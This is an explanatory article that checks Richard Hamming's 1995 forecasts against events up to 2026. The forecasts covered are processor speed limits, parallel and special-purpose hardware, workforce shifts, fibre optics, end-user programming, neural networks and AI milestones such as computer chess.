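# Richard Hamming's forecasts about computing and AI and how they have held up

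## The lectures, the book and Hamming's way of forecasting

Richard Hamming (1915–1998) was an American mathematician and one of the first people to use computers for science. He invented error-correcting codes, which add extra digits to a message so that the receiving machine can find and correct transmission errors. Late in life he taught a course meant to prepare military officers for the technology of 2020, at the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. In it he made many forecasts about how fast computers would get, who would program them, what work they would take over and how far artificial intelligence (AI) would come. Most of these forecasts can now be checked against events up to the end of 2026.

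His confidence in computers began at Los Alamos, where he worked on calculations for the first atomic bomb in 1945 and 1946. Hamming (1997) recalled in *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering* that nobody could test a small bomb first, because a mass of material is either critical or not. The designers had to compute instead, on primitive IBM accounting machines, and Hamming concluded that computers would replace many other kinds of experiment. He took that idea to Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, where he worked from 1946 to 1976. His bosses there had built their reputations on pencil-and-paper mathematics and thought computers were beneath a real mathematician. He then taught at the Naval Postgraduate School until his death.

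### The course, the book and the year 2020

Hamming gave 31 lectures between 28 March and 6 June 1995, in a course his students sometimes called *Hamming on Hamming*. Three of them, on 7, 11 and 13 April, were about AI. The school filmed the lectures, and Dudley Knox Library's *Richard Hamming* offers restored versions of the videos. A text of the book existed by then, since Hamming (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, told the class that his material that day was "somewhat different than it is in the book, but not too different". Gordon and Breach published the book in 1997. Its second chapter has figures from 1992 and 1993, so it makes sense to date the forecasts to about 1995 rather than to the year of publication. Stripe Press reissued the book on 26 May 2020 with a new foreword and more than 70 redrawn graphs and charts, according to *Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, a page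 from the bookseller Porchlight Books.

In the preface Hamming called 2020 "a convenient date" and joked about 20/20 foresight, but he had a reason for choosing it. *Learning to Learn* (2004), the slide set for the opening lecture, gives 2020 as the likely time of the students' greatest contributions. Hamming considered it well known that technical knowledge had doubled every 17 years since Newton. At that rate it would grow by a factor of 2^(25/17), or nearly three, between 1995 and 2020. He also repeated a common claim that half of what an engineer learns at school is obsolete within 15 years. If both figures are roughly right, officers who learned only the technology of 1995 would have known little of use by the peak of their careers. He complained that most teachers avoid discussing the future by replying that no one can know it.

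### How he made a forecast

Hamming had read somewhere that there are 76 methods of predicting the future, and he took the number as a sign that none of them is reliable. (*The future of science and engineering* (1990), an earlier paper of his, put the number at more than a hundred.) The crudest method is to assume that tomorrow will be like today. The next is to assume that the present rate of change will continue. He objected to this second method because the answer depends on which quantity the forecaster extends, and because the trend is a difference measured over a short time, so small errors and local accidents can swamp it.

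He showed the class both the use and the danger of such calculations. Two popular claims were that knowledge doubles every 17 years and that 90% of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now. The claims agree well enough. If the number of scientists doubles every D years and each scientist lives for L years, the share of all scientists so far who are still alive is 1 − 2^(−L/D). With D = 17 and L = 55 the share is 89%, and an exact 90% needs L = 17 × log₂10, about 56.5 years. The danger is that a curve can fit the past very well and still be useless for predicting the future. According to *the art of doing science and engineering*, jdranpariya's notes on the recorded lecture, Hamming then ran the same growth over 340 years, which is twenty doublings or a factor of about a million, and got an impossible answer.

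His alternative was to look for "the fundamental forces involved". He did not define the phrase, but his examples suggest he meant lasting reasons for people to change what they do, such as a large and growing difference in cost. A forecaster who identifies such a force can predict the direction of change and when it will stop, because growth flattens once the reason for it runs out (he drew this as an S-curve). The forces he listed included laws, habits, egos and inertia, which he expected to limit the future more than technology would.

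Hamming wanted forecasters to ask separately what is possible, what is likely to happen, and what is desirable. He assigned the first question to science and the second to engineering, by which he meant the human factors that select one future out of all the possible ones. The third was a matter of ethics, and wherever the desirable differed from the likely, a person had found something worth trying to change. The internet pioneer Vinton Cerf likewise called confusing what is feasible with what will be commonplace a key failing of prediction, according to Joanna Mancey's 1997 report on a conference about the next fifty years of computing. Hamming contributed an essay, "How to Think About Trends", to the book that accompanied the conference, Denning and Metcalfe's *Beyond Calculation* (1997). In Mancey's article, he says that it takes a brave person or a fool to make a detailed forecast for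 half a century.

None of this is a procedure that someone else could follow to get the same answer. Hamming said in 1990 that imagination had served him better in the long run than either history or trends, provided one thinks hard and rejects one's first opinions. For many years he also spent his Friday afternoons at work, about 10% of his time, on the future of computing.

Hamming generally expected forecasts to err in the way described by a saying he quoted, that short-term predictions are always optimistic and long-term predictions always pessimistic. He passed on the explanation that long-term predictions fall short because people find compound growth hard to grasp. Money growing at 6% a year doubles in about 12 years and grows sixteenfold in 48, but someone who simply adds 6% of the original sum every year expects less than fourfold growth in 48 years. Hamming thought computing had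 followed this pattern, with machines becoming faster, cheaper and more widespread than forecast.

AI was his exception. Hamming wrote that almost all the leaders of the field had made long-term predictions which had almost never come true, and that these were not likely to come true within his students' lifetimes, "though many will in the fullness of time". That is itself a forecast, and the period it covers is still running, since an officer who was thirty in 1995 turned 61 in 2026. It cannot fully succeed until the last of those officers has died, and it will fail if the predicted things arrive before then. It is also weakly supported by his own standards, because in that passage he names no force that would hold AI back. He extrapolates from the field's record of failure, which is close to the method he had dismissed a page earlier.

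In his chapter on experts, Hamming warned that they have an amazing record of calling something impossible just before somebody does it. Every proof of impossibility rests on assumptions, and experts seldom check whether those assumptions still hold. One patent office rejected a device for raising water more than 33 feet because it was impossible according to the textbooks. The inventor then lifted water to the roof of the patent office's building by using standing waves in the pipe, which the textbook argument did not cover.

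Hamming had made the same mistake himself, in a story that Wagen (2023) quotes in *Book Review*. His colleague John Tukey suggested to him the basic ideas of the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of splitting a signal into its component frequencies. The method was completely impractical on the calculator Hamming had then. Tukey brought the idea up again some years later, when Hamming had a better machine, an IBM 650. Hamming remembered only that it was one of Tukey's few bad ideas. He had forgotten that it was impractical only because of the old equipment, and so he missed one of the most useful algorithms of the century. He concluded that one should remember the reason for a judgment as well as the judgment, because the reason may stop applying.

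Hamming thought a forecast could be worth making even if it was inaccurate. He compared a career to a drunken sailor's walk. After n random steps, the sailor is on average about √n steps from where he started (100 steps after taking 10,000), but if something draws him in one direction, he covers a distance proportional to n. Hamming told his students that a vision of the future provides that direction, and that its accuracy "matters less than you might suppose". This may well be good career advice, but it isn't evidence that his forecasts were right.

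### What counts as being right

Hamming gave a year for some of his predictions. He guessed that in 2020 less than 25% of the civilian workforce would be "handling things" and the rest would handle information. A dated forecast is either right or wrong, provided people agree on what counts as handling things. Far more often his forecasts were directional, meaning he predicted that something would grow, shrink or arrive but gave no year. For example, he expected much of the control of robots to pass to neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules. Directional forecasts are harder to refute because a defender can always ask for more time, so they should earn less credit when they succeed.

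Hamming asked people to trust his forecasts because he understood the forces at work, so testing a forecast means checking both whether it came true and whether it did so for the reason he gave.

In the book, Hamming recalls telling the heads of Bell Laboratories in the middle or late 1950s that they did one experiment in ten on computers and nine in the laboratory, and that this would be reversed before he left. There is early evidence that he did make this prediction. Stuff Nobody Cares About's *In 1961 Dr. Richard W. Hamming Predicted The Harmful Effects*, a blog post about a talk he gave in Denver in December 1961, includes the same reversal from 10% to 90%, but without the deadline. By the time of the book he put the computers' share at between 90% and 99%, though he cited no count. He attributed the shift to simulation being cheaper and more flexible and able to do things no laboratory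 can, and he inferred that scientists were looking "less and less at Nature".

Suppose a laboratory does 10 experiments on the computer and 90 at the bench. If 80 of the bench experiments move to the computer, the computer's share rises to 90%, and scientists are looking at nature less. If instead all 90 bench experiments continue, but computing gets so cheap that people run 810 simulations, the share is also 90%, and scientists are looking at nature as much as before. Hamming's account of science turning away from nature is right only in the first case, but his number is right in both, so the percentage alone cannot show which one happened.

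### What readers have said since the reissue

Nobody appears to have scored the forecasts systematically, and the existing comments come from bloggers and reviewers, none of them AI researchers. Victor's new *Foreword*, dated December 2018, discusses Hamming's style of thinking and his idea of science as public service, but not his predictions.

Wagen gave the most sweeping praise, writing in May 2023 that the world Hamming had in mind "is almost exactly our world today". He cited the computerization of organizations and society, the pace of innovation and the merging of science with engineering. These are weak evidence of foresight, because they describe only general directions and computerization was well under way in 1995. In *the art of doing science and engineering*, the reviewer who signs as bret picked a more specific forecast. Hamming expected a single optical fibre into each house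 to carry telephone, radio, television and perhaps newspaper articles chosen to suit the reader. According to bret, this is a prediction of the internet that "got very close". Hamming was close on the single line but further off on the mechanism, since he imagined a digital filter in the home picking out one channel from many, and bret notes the resemblance to cable television.

*Dave's book review for The Art of Doing Science and Engineering* is the fullest check, a chapter-by-chapter assessment written in 2025 by a programmer named Dave. He says Hamming was entirely right that computers would take over entertainment and that general-purpose chips would beat custom ones in most uses. He also credits Hamming with seeing that machines would dominate chess, and with taking AI seriously when its importance was not obvious to everyone. But he thinks Hamming underestimated how messy medicine is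 when he suggested that programs might replace doctors. Hamming also expected routine jobs to go, whereas Dave observes that computers moved into creative work before menial work. Dave also doubts the forecast that computers would get only about a hundred times faster. But that forecast was about single-processor machines, and the supercomputers Dave compares it with are huge clusters of processors. Dave himself says the comparison is hard to make.

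Some of these verdicts will depend on when the reader makes them. In March 2021, Van Horn's *Two Sides of the AI Coin* quoted Hamming's 1995 remark that the experts' predictions about AI over the previous thirty years had not come true, and called the remark "still-valid". Most people had not yet used a large language model, a very large neural network trained to predict text and the basis of today's AI assistants. Nor had AI agents, language models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor, become widespread. Similarly, the AI researcher Rodney Brooks had used certain old predictions to show how badly forecasts can age, but he now concedes that, another 37 years on, they have aged well.

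## Computer speed and the shift to digital information

Hamming thought the ordinary computer of his day, a single-processor machine that carries out one stream of instructions in order, was getting close to its top speed. He called this the von Neumann type and lectured on its history in *History of Computers* on 31 March 1995. He makes the argument more fully in his book, where he works out how growth slows and then uses physics to estimate where it has to stop.

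### The S-curve

The simplest model of growth makes the rate proportional to the present size, as with compound interest: dy/dt = ky. The solution, y = Ae^(kt), grows forever. Hamming objected that everything has a limit, even knowledge, since people have to record it somewhere. He therefore made growth proportional to the room left below a limit L as well, which gives dy/dt = ky(L − y). Measuring size as a fraction of the limit (z = y/L) and time in suitable units (x = kLt) removes the constants:

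dz/dx = z(1 − z)

To solve this, divide both sides by z(1 − z) and split 1/[z(1 − z)] into 1/z + 1/(1 − z). Integrating gives ln z − ln(1 − z) = x + c. Writing A for e^c and rearranging,

z = A/(A + e^(−x))

With A = 1, z is about 2% of the limit at x = −4, 50% at x = 0 and 98% at x = 4. *Foundations of the Digital (Discrete) Revolution* (2004), the slide set for the lecture on this model, also gives a more flexible version, dz/dx = z^a(1 − z)^b. In that version, growth is fastest at z = a/(a + b), so the curve doesn't have to be symmetrical.

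The model has a serious weakness for forecasting. While z is small, 1 − z is nearly 1 and the curve looks almost the same as unlimited exponential growth, so nobody can estimate L from the early data. Hamming avoided this problem by taking L from physics.

### Atoms, light and heat

Hamming used three physical limits: heat, the size of atoms and the speed of light. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, and a signal in a wire goes about 7/10 as fast, so a fast computer needs its parts close together. How close they can get depends on how small a transistor can be. A transistor relies on impurity atoms, typically around one in a million, and Hamming could imagine a transistor that worked with 1,000 impurity atoms. It would contain a billion atoms, the number in a cube 1,000 atoms on a side. Connections sometimes run ten device lengths or more, and he felt that getting below 100,000 atoms between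 some connected devices was "really pushing things". The book says a signal would take 3 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to cover that distance. By Hamming's figure that a signal travels 300 atoms in a thousandth of a picosecond, it should take a third of a picosecond.

Hamming's argument from atoms was too pessimistic. At the spacing he used, 1,000 atoms span about a micrometre. The chipmaker AMD makes its Ryzen 9000 desktop processors with what it calls a 4-nanometre process. That name is no longer a literal measurement, but the transistors are far smaller than a micrometre. The speed of light hasn't been the main obstacle either, since light travels about 5 cm during one cycle of a processor running at 5.7 billion cycles a second.

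According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the speed of a program running as a single stream of instructions grew by more than 50% a year until about 2004, and much more slowly afterwards. Clock rates stalled mainly because higher rates needed too much power, which chips turn into heat. In 2011 the council thought a chip running at 4.7 GHz (billion cycles a second) might be an exception to this stall. Wccftech's *Rumor Claims Intel Coyote Cove P-Cores For Nova Lake CPUs Have Higher* reports that the fastest current desktop chips from both AMD and Intel reach 5.7 GHz, and that an earlier Intel generation passed 6 GHz. PC Gamer's *AMD Zen 6 server processors have me hopeful* reports that AMD's new server chips will run at up to 5 GHz, the same as the previous generation.

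### Two ceilings and a current processor

Hamming put the fastest single-processor machine of 1990 at 10^9 operations a second and expected "probably another factor of speed of around 100", which makes 10^11. The same chapter includes a curve that Los Alamos had fitted to the fastest computers on the market, starting in 1943. Some twenty years in advance, the curve correctly predicted a speed of about 3 × 10^8 for 1987. But it levels off at 3.576 × 10^9, which is only 3.6 times Hamming's 1990 figure and 28 times lower than the limit he expected. Hamming did not comment on the gap between the two limits.

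Testing the ceilings requires separating clock rate from operations per second, which is the clock rate times the number of operations completed in each cycle. One core (a single processor within a chip) of AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X runs at up to 5.7 GHz. AMD (2025) gives 32 operations per cycle for a core of this design, Zen 5. The core has two 512-bit arithmetic units, and each does a multiplication and an addition on eight 64-bit numbers per cycle (2 × 2 × 8 = 32). At 5.7 GHz, that is 1.8 × 10^11 operations a second.

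That theoretical peak is realistic. Chips and Cheese's *Zen 5’s AVX-512 Frequency Behavior* reports tests in which a core kept both units busy at about 5.7 GHz. It settled at about 5.5 GHz when it also had to load numbers from its cache, the small fast memory beside the core. Cohen and Subramony (2024) explained in *Next Generation “Zen 5” Core* that the core can dispatch at most eight instructions per cycle, so counting instructions instead of arithmetic gives a lower figure.

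| What counts as an operation | One core, per second | Relative to 3.576 × 10^9 | Relative to 10^11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clock cycle | 5.7 × 10^9 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| One instruction | 4.6 × 10^10 | 13 | 0.46 |
| One arithmetic step on a 64-bit number | 1.8 × 10^11 | 51 | 1.8 |

The bottom row is probably the fairest comparison, because Hamming described his 10^9 machine as doing floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part). By that measure, the Los Alamos ceiling was far too low, and Hamming's was too low by less than a factor of two. However, a unit that works on eight numbers at once could be considered a parallel machine, and Hamming himself called extra arithmetic units "small steps towards highly parallel computers". If such units don't count, no core has reached his ceiling yet.

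Either way, this was a very good forecast. Speeds had risen a millionfold between the IBM 701 of the 1950s and 1990, and his forecast was within a small factor of actual speeds three decades later. Growth has slowed but not quite ended. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) looks at 9,161 results on a standard test from 2017 to 2024 and finds that scores were still improving, even though clock rates had stopped rising.

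### Parallel machines and special-purpose chips

Hamming took the growing interest in parallel machines, which work on many parts of a problem at once, as a sign that single processors were near saturation. He wasn't sure whether parallel machines would continue the old S-curve or start a new one, and they started a new one. The world's fastest ranked supercomputer, China's LineShine, does 2.198 × 10^18 operations a second with 13,789,440 cores, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Each core therefore does about 1.6 × 10^11 operations a second, which is close to the speed of the desktop core above and to Hamming's ceiling, and nearly all the rest of the machine's speed comes from the number of cores.

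Hamming also thought it unlikely that a standard design for parallel computers would emerge, and expected "trouble and dissipation" as people pursued competing designs. He has been right so far at the top of the supercomputer ranking. Five machines exceeded 10^18 operations a second in November 2026. Four use accelerators, extra chips that do large amounts of similar arithmetic, while the fifth, LineShine, has only general-purpose processors with 304 cores each (翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*). American export controls had kept LineShine's builders from buying US graphics processors, so the law helped keep the designs different. This fits Hamming's warning that legal, social and economic conditions often limit what is technically feasible.

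His advice on special-purpose chips has held up less consistently. "Hence beware of special purpose chips!" he wrote, though he conceded that they are often essential. He thought engineers wanted their own chips partly out of ego and overlooked the advantages of general-purpose ones. Other users of a general-purpose chip find the errors, help write the manuals and press the manufacturer for improvements, and the chip can be reprogrammed for a new task. His example was the Intel 4004, which originated when a maker of custom chips saw that one small programmable computer could replace many separate designs.

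Graphics processors fit this reasoning quite well. They began as special-purpose chips for drawing images, but manufacturers made them programmable, and many users then built scientific and AI software for them. AI accelerators such as Google's tensor processing units fit it less well, because they give up some flexibility to do the matrix multiplications in neural networks efficiently, and Google has kept building new generations for its own data centres.

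Hamming's warning against special chips assumed that the owner of one would be almost its only user and would spread the design cost over few units. That isn't true of a company running one kind of calculation on a huge number of chips, but the warning still makes sense for an engineer who needs a few thousand.

### A succession of workloads

Hamming had seen experts badly underestimate the demand for computing. At a meeting about the IBM 701, he and his colleagues all believed that the 18 planned machines would saturate the market for many years. They had considered only the kinds of work they were already doing.

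Hamming's records at Bell Laboratories suggested a better model. Scientific computing there grew exponentially and then flattened, because a fixed number of scientists can propose only so many problems. In *History of Computer Applications* (2003), the slide set for his lecture of 6 April 1995, he asks how many problems 1,000 research scientists can pose in a day. Engineering work was then added to the scientific work, followed by military work and by word processing and other symbol handling. Each type of work followed its own S-curve, but the total kept growing at a fairly steady percentage rate.

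Sustained exponential growth in computing requires each new use to be much bigger than the last. Hamming's computing doubled roughly every 18 months for years. At that rate, if a new workload takes over every six years, the total has to double four times in between, which is 16-fold growth. A series of equally large workloads would give only straight-line growth.

Hamming expected pattern recognition, such as speech recognition, radar and the analysis of pictures, to be the next big area, though he doubted that anyone could solve the problem in its most general form. He thought virtual reality would become a large consumer of computing, and that its economic value "assures us this will happen". He expected AI to come after these, once its results justified the cost of the computing. He gave no years for these forecasts.

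翁 cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's installed AI computing in 2026 equals more than 15 million Nvidia H100 graphics processors, with the amount added each quarter growing 2.5-fold a year. By contrast, the combined speed of the 500 ranked supercomputers, traditionally built for science and engineering, rose by only 4.4% in six months. In November 2026, 27 of the 500 were new, the fewest in the list's history. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, linked this to AI data centres absorbing new hardware.

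Scientific computing is leveling off while a newer workload, AI, grows rapidly, which fits the pattern Hamming described. He thought scientific computing would level off because scientists would run out of problems to propose. The cause seems partly different in 2026, because scientists also have to compete with AI companies for machines.

The order he predicted is harder to judge. Speech and image recognition did become commercially useful before general AI assistants, as he expected. But they came to depend on the same neural networks and hardware, so pattern recognition now looks more like an early part of the AI workload than a separate curve before it. Virtual reality with headsets has never created nearly as much demand for computing as AI has. Hamming mentioned amusement as well as practical uses, though, so his virtual reality could include three-dimensional video games. The forecast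 looks better on that reading, because game sales funded much of the development of the graphics processors that AI later used.

### Who handles things, and how large firms are

Hamming guessed that by 2020 less than 25% of the US civilian workforce would be "handling things", which extended a long trend of work moving from farms to factories to offices. His slides give the figure as 25%, with the other 75% handling information. He noted that in 1993 government already employed more people than manufacturing.

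Whether he was right depends on who counts as handling things. If it is everyone employed in manufacturing, construction and mining, the forecast was right by a wide margin, but it was already true when he made it. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll figures, those industries had roughly 14% of jobs in 2020 and about 20% in 1995.

Counting by occupation is a better test, because a factory employs accountants and a bank employs electricians. Production, transport, construction, repair and farm workers fell from somewhat more than a quarter of employed Americans in 1995 to a little more than a fifth in 2020. Hamming's guess is also correct by this measure, and this time it predicted a real change. Including transport workers fits his usage, since he listed an airplane ride among material goods.

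Adding service workers such as cooks, cleaners and care aides brings the total to more than a third, and the forecast fails. A cook handles things, but a care aide mostly looks after people, which fits neither of Hamming's categories. He was right that fewer people would make and move goods, but wrong to assume that everyone else would handle information.

Hamming's forecast that smaller, loosely connected organizations would replace most large companies in the long run has held up less well. He thought computers gave top managers the power to micromanage and that few would be able to resist using it. Junior managers would then get no practice at making decisions, and ideas from the people doing the work would have no effect. He gave the example of a firm that sold computer and legal services to small brokerages.

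According to the Census Bureau, firms with at least 500 employees had a little under half of private-sector jobs in the mid-1990s and a little over half by 2020. This is the opposite of what Hamming forecast, although he said "in the long run" and could still prove right. Small firms now buy many services, including computing, from outside, as he expected, but the sellers are often very large companies. At the end of 2025, five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of the world's AI computing, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by 翁. Hamming saw how computers could make a large organization worse at its work, but he gave too little weight to the advantages of size when the equipment is this expensive.

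### Fibre optics

Hamming used the long-distance telephone to explain why digital signals had replaced continuous ones. A voice signal crossing 3,000 miles might need 60 amplifiers, each with a gain of 100, for a total amplification of 10^120. Every amplifier also magnifies the errors made before it. A digital repeater only has to detect whether a pulse has arrived and send out a fresh one, so small errors disappear at each stage.

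He believed the next step would be solitons, which are pulses that keep their shape as they travel. In 1993 engineers were still arguing over whether to use them for a trans-Pacific cable, but he expected them to become the dominant method in the long run because they are simple to amplify. Many others were also optimistic about solitons. SIAM News' *Making Waves* described them as a technology that might be fundamental to the communications revolution. Lerner's *Solitons maintain pulse shape indefinitely* reported that they might carry three to ten times as much information as the systems that telephone companies were then installing.

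Solitons did not become the standard way to send optical signals. Slides from a 2017 tutorial on the website of ARIN, North America's internet address registry, show that plain on-off pulses carried essentially all optical signals at speeds up to 10 billion bits a second. Most long-haul links at the time used methods that vary the light wave's phase, and sometimes its strength, to carry several bits at once.

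Hamming correctly predicted that optical amplifiers would become standard equipment. Early fibre systems turned light into an electrical signal, amplified it and turned it back into light, and he found it "hard to imagine a worse system design". *Fiber-Optic Communication Systems* (Agrawal, 2007) dates optical amplifiers to 1990 and wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many colours of light through one fibre, to 1996. These amplifiers also work on ordinary signals, which probably removed much of the reason to switch to solitons.

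Hamming called it "fairly clear" that fibre would eventually replace the line from the street to the house, as it now has in much of the world. He also asked whether cable companies would be willing to share the business with telephone companies, and in the United States many of them still sell internet access over their own coaxial lines. He expected trouble for satellites because only a limited number can be parked above the equator. SpaceX's Starlink avoids that limit by using thousands of satellites in low orbits, which don't need to stay over one spot.

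Hamming thought it was only a matter of time before major parts of the wiring inside computers became optical. He also wondered about optical circuit boards and switches, and about chips powered by light falling on a photocell. Optical connections came first between computers and have been moving inward. Fibre is common between the racks of a data centre, Google uses optical switches to connect its AI chips, and manufacturers have begun to put optical parts in the same package as networking chips.

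Cost may explain why light replaced metal wires in longer connections first. Hamming quoted a 1992 estimate that a connection cost about a dollar between cabinets, ten cents between circuit boards, one cent between chips and a thousandth of a cent within a chip. Light offered the most benefit where connections were long and expensive. Metal wires still connect the transistors on ordinary processors.

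## Programming, neural networks and the arrival of AI

Hamming could take the limits of hardware from physics, but for software he had only what he called "less firm limits", drawn from decades of watching people program. He expected the programming problem, his name for the cost and difficulty of telling a computer what to do, to last because "the fundamental bottleneck is the human animal". He quoted an estimate that better languages and methods had made programmers about 90 times as productive over 30 years. (The separate gains in the estimate multiply to about 105, but he rounded down along the way.) That is about 16% a year, which he considered almost nothing next to the growth in machine speed.

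### Who would write the programs in 2020

Hamming was nevertheless hopeful about programming. He thought that by 2020 it would be "fairly universal practice" for application experts to prepare the programs themselves. These are people who know the field a program serves, such as chemists or accountants, but aren't programmers by trade.

Hamming was extending a trend he had lived through. The first programmers wrote instructions in binary, with the actual storage address of every number. Symbolic names then replaced the binary codes, although Hamming guessed that only about 1% of the older programmers were interested at first. FORTRAN let people write formulas much as they had at school, and his group used it to produce almost ten times as much as others did for about the same effort. Each step hid more of the machine from the user, and Hamming expected that people with problems to solve would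 eventually use the computer without an intermediary.

The forecast was wrong as of 2020, although many application experts did write programs. An accountant who fills a spreadsheet with formulas is programming. *Estimating the Numbers of End Users and End User Programmers* (Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers, 2005) projected that over 55 million Americans would use spreadsheets or databases at work in 2012, and that over 13 million would describe themselves as programmers, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers. Scientists also wrote much of their own code. In a 2014 Software Sustainability Institute survey of British university researchers, 56% said they developed software.

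But accountants already had spreadsheets in 1995, and scientists already wrote programs. For the forecast to come true, the practice had to spread to most other software, and it didn't. Professional developers still wrote the operating systems, banking systems and phone apps that most people used. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.8 million software developers and testers in the United States in 2020 and expected that number to grow by 22% over ten years. Hamming could be right under a loose enough definition of programming. He remarked that most people can program if using a cash machine counts, but by that definition the forecast had come true before he made it.

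By 2026 anyone could describe a program in plain English and have an AI agent write it. The most extreme example of an application expert doing this is the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who in November 2026 released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Alpöge isn't a typical application expert, though. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) points out that he is also an expert in AI and guided the work for months.

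There is less evidence about ordinary chemists and accountants. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes a scheme to give 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to the company's best models, but access alone doesn't show how many of them now write programs they would once have asked a programmer to write.

The best-known figures are about professional engineers. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, while its engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. Those engineers are computer experts, so the figure isn't evidence that application experts have replaced them. Anthropic is also an odd test of the forecast because its field of application is computing.

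Hamming considered only that the application expert or the computer expert might write the program, not the computer itself. The practice he forecast has become feasible for many small programs, but only after the date he gave, and nobody has shown that it is fairly universal.

### The argument from language

Hamming also argued that the programming problem would persist until somebody understood language much better. He said a programming language must suit people, and because people make mistakes, it needs redundancy, which is extra material that lets a reader notice and repair an error. He estimated that spoken English is about 60% redundant and written English about 40%. In the programming language APL, by contrast, changing one letter can give a valid program with a completely different meaning. He thought FORTRAN had outlived more logical languages such as Algol because it fitted how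 people already thought.

Hamming then claimed that nobody understood natural language as an engineering matter. In the early 1950s he took a well-known language expert, Professor Pei, to see an IBM 701 and asked him over lunch about "the engineering efficiencies of languages". Hamming wanted to know how much redundancy a language should have, why languages have as many irregular verbs and synonyms as they do, and how to design one for communication between a fallible human and a reliable machine. Pei instead told him how various languages form their plurals. Hamming had noticed few studies of the question since.

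From these two claims he concluded that the software problem "simply will not go away" until people did that basic work. He could point to one successful prediction. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers (Muehlhauser 2016, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*). Hamming predicted at the time that the project's attempt to use AI in programming would fail, because he didn't see the Japanese studying language in his sense. By his account, the AI didn't work as advertised, although the machines did.

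Large language models let people program in English, so at least one part of this argument has to be wrong. One could say that they refute the claim that nobody understands language as engineering. Hamming asked about redundancy, for example, and the developers of these models measure very precisely how predictable a text is. If a model gives the actual next word a probability p, that word carries −log₂ p bits of information for the model, and developers train the model to make the average as small as possible. In 1951 Hamming's colleague Claude Shannon had to estimate predictability by asking people to guess the next letter. He got roughly one bit per letter, compared with 4.75 bits if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, which makes English nearly 80% redundant. Developers can also test how often an English request leads to a working program. Engineers in other fields rely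 on measurements like these without a complete theory of their materials.

The other answer is that language models bypass the claim. Developers didn't have to find out why English has irregular verbs to build these models. They wrote a general learning procedure and supplied a huge amount of text, and the procedure adjusted billions of numbers until the model predicted the text well. Hamming wanted principles for designing a better language between people and machines, but users instead got machines that can cope with most of the ambiguities of ordinary English.

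The second answer is more convincing. Measuring redundancy settles only one of Hamming's questions, and most of what he said about the lack of understanding still holds. But he was wrong to assume that the understanding had to come before the solution, and his own book gives reasons to doubt that assumption. He thought natural languages, which nobody designed, suited people fairly well because they had evolved for so long. He also tells how the programmers of the EDSAC, an early Cambridge computer, wrote an interpreter (a program that carries out instructions in another language) and put it in an appendix. He believed they had no idea how general their invention was.

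Hamming observed that there is often no well-defined job at the start, and that people discover what they want while writing the program. This part of the programming problem remains. Being able to ask for a program in English doesn't help much with it, although a person can find out what they want sooner by having an agent build a trial version.

### The field he skipped

Two pages later in the same chapter, Hamming described neural networks, the solution that bypassed his argument. They improve with simple feedback on whether a result is acceptable. He wrote that "in a way" they represent a solution to the programming problem, since after building one "they are really not programmed at all". He called them a coming field that would probably play a large part in the future of computers, but said he would have to skip them in the book and gave no reason.

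Hamming was right about the general direction and about the reason for it. He expected one general piece of code to cover a broad class of problems, so the programmer would do little more than call it. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, succeeded largely because nobody could write adequate rules for recognising a face or translating a sentence. Developers now use versions of one network design, the transformer, for text, images and the structure of proteins.

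Neural networks had already produced some results by 1995. LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories had trained one to read handwritten postcode digits in 1989. But the field had a history of disappointment. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple networks could not do certain things, and Muehlhauser cites a standard textbook's account that research funding then "dwindled to almost nothing". Funding recovered in the 1980s, but networks became the dominant method for image recognition only after 2012, when Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won a major contest with a network trained on two graphics processors. The transformer followed in 2017.

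Hamming also wondered whether networks that were not merely simulated on a digital computer might do things no digital computer can. That possibility has hardly mattered, because nearly all successful networks run on digital computers. He treated networks as a way to avoid programming and language as an obstacle to it, but he missed the connection between the two and never suggested that a network might learn language.

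### Chess and Go

Hamming's main evidence against AI's leaders was a set of four predictions for the next ten years, which Herbert Simon delivered at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon and Newell (1958) published them in *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

| Predicted by 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be the world chess champion | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
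| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 on a generous reading, 2026 on a strict one |
| Critics will accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | Computers composed music well before 1995, but there is no agreed test |
| Most psychological theories will take the form of programs or statements about programs | This has not happened |

The deadlines had all passed by 1995, so Hamming could safely say that the predictions had failed. He also forecast that the leaders' long-term predictions were unlikely to come true within his students' lifetimes. That forecast failed as a general rule when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in May 1997, two years after the lectures and in the year the book came out. Hamming had expected the chess prediction to come true, and wrote in his chapter on games that it appeared "merely a matter of time".

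He was also right about how the machine would win at chess. Chess programs were examining millions of positions a second, while human players reported looking at 50 to 100 before a move. Hamming said the programs solved the problem "by volume of computations" instead of insight. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second.

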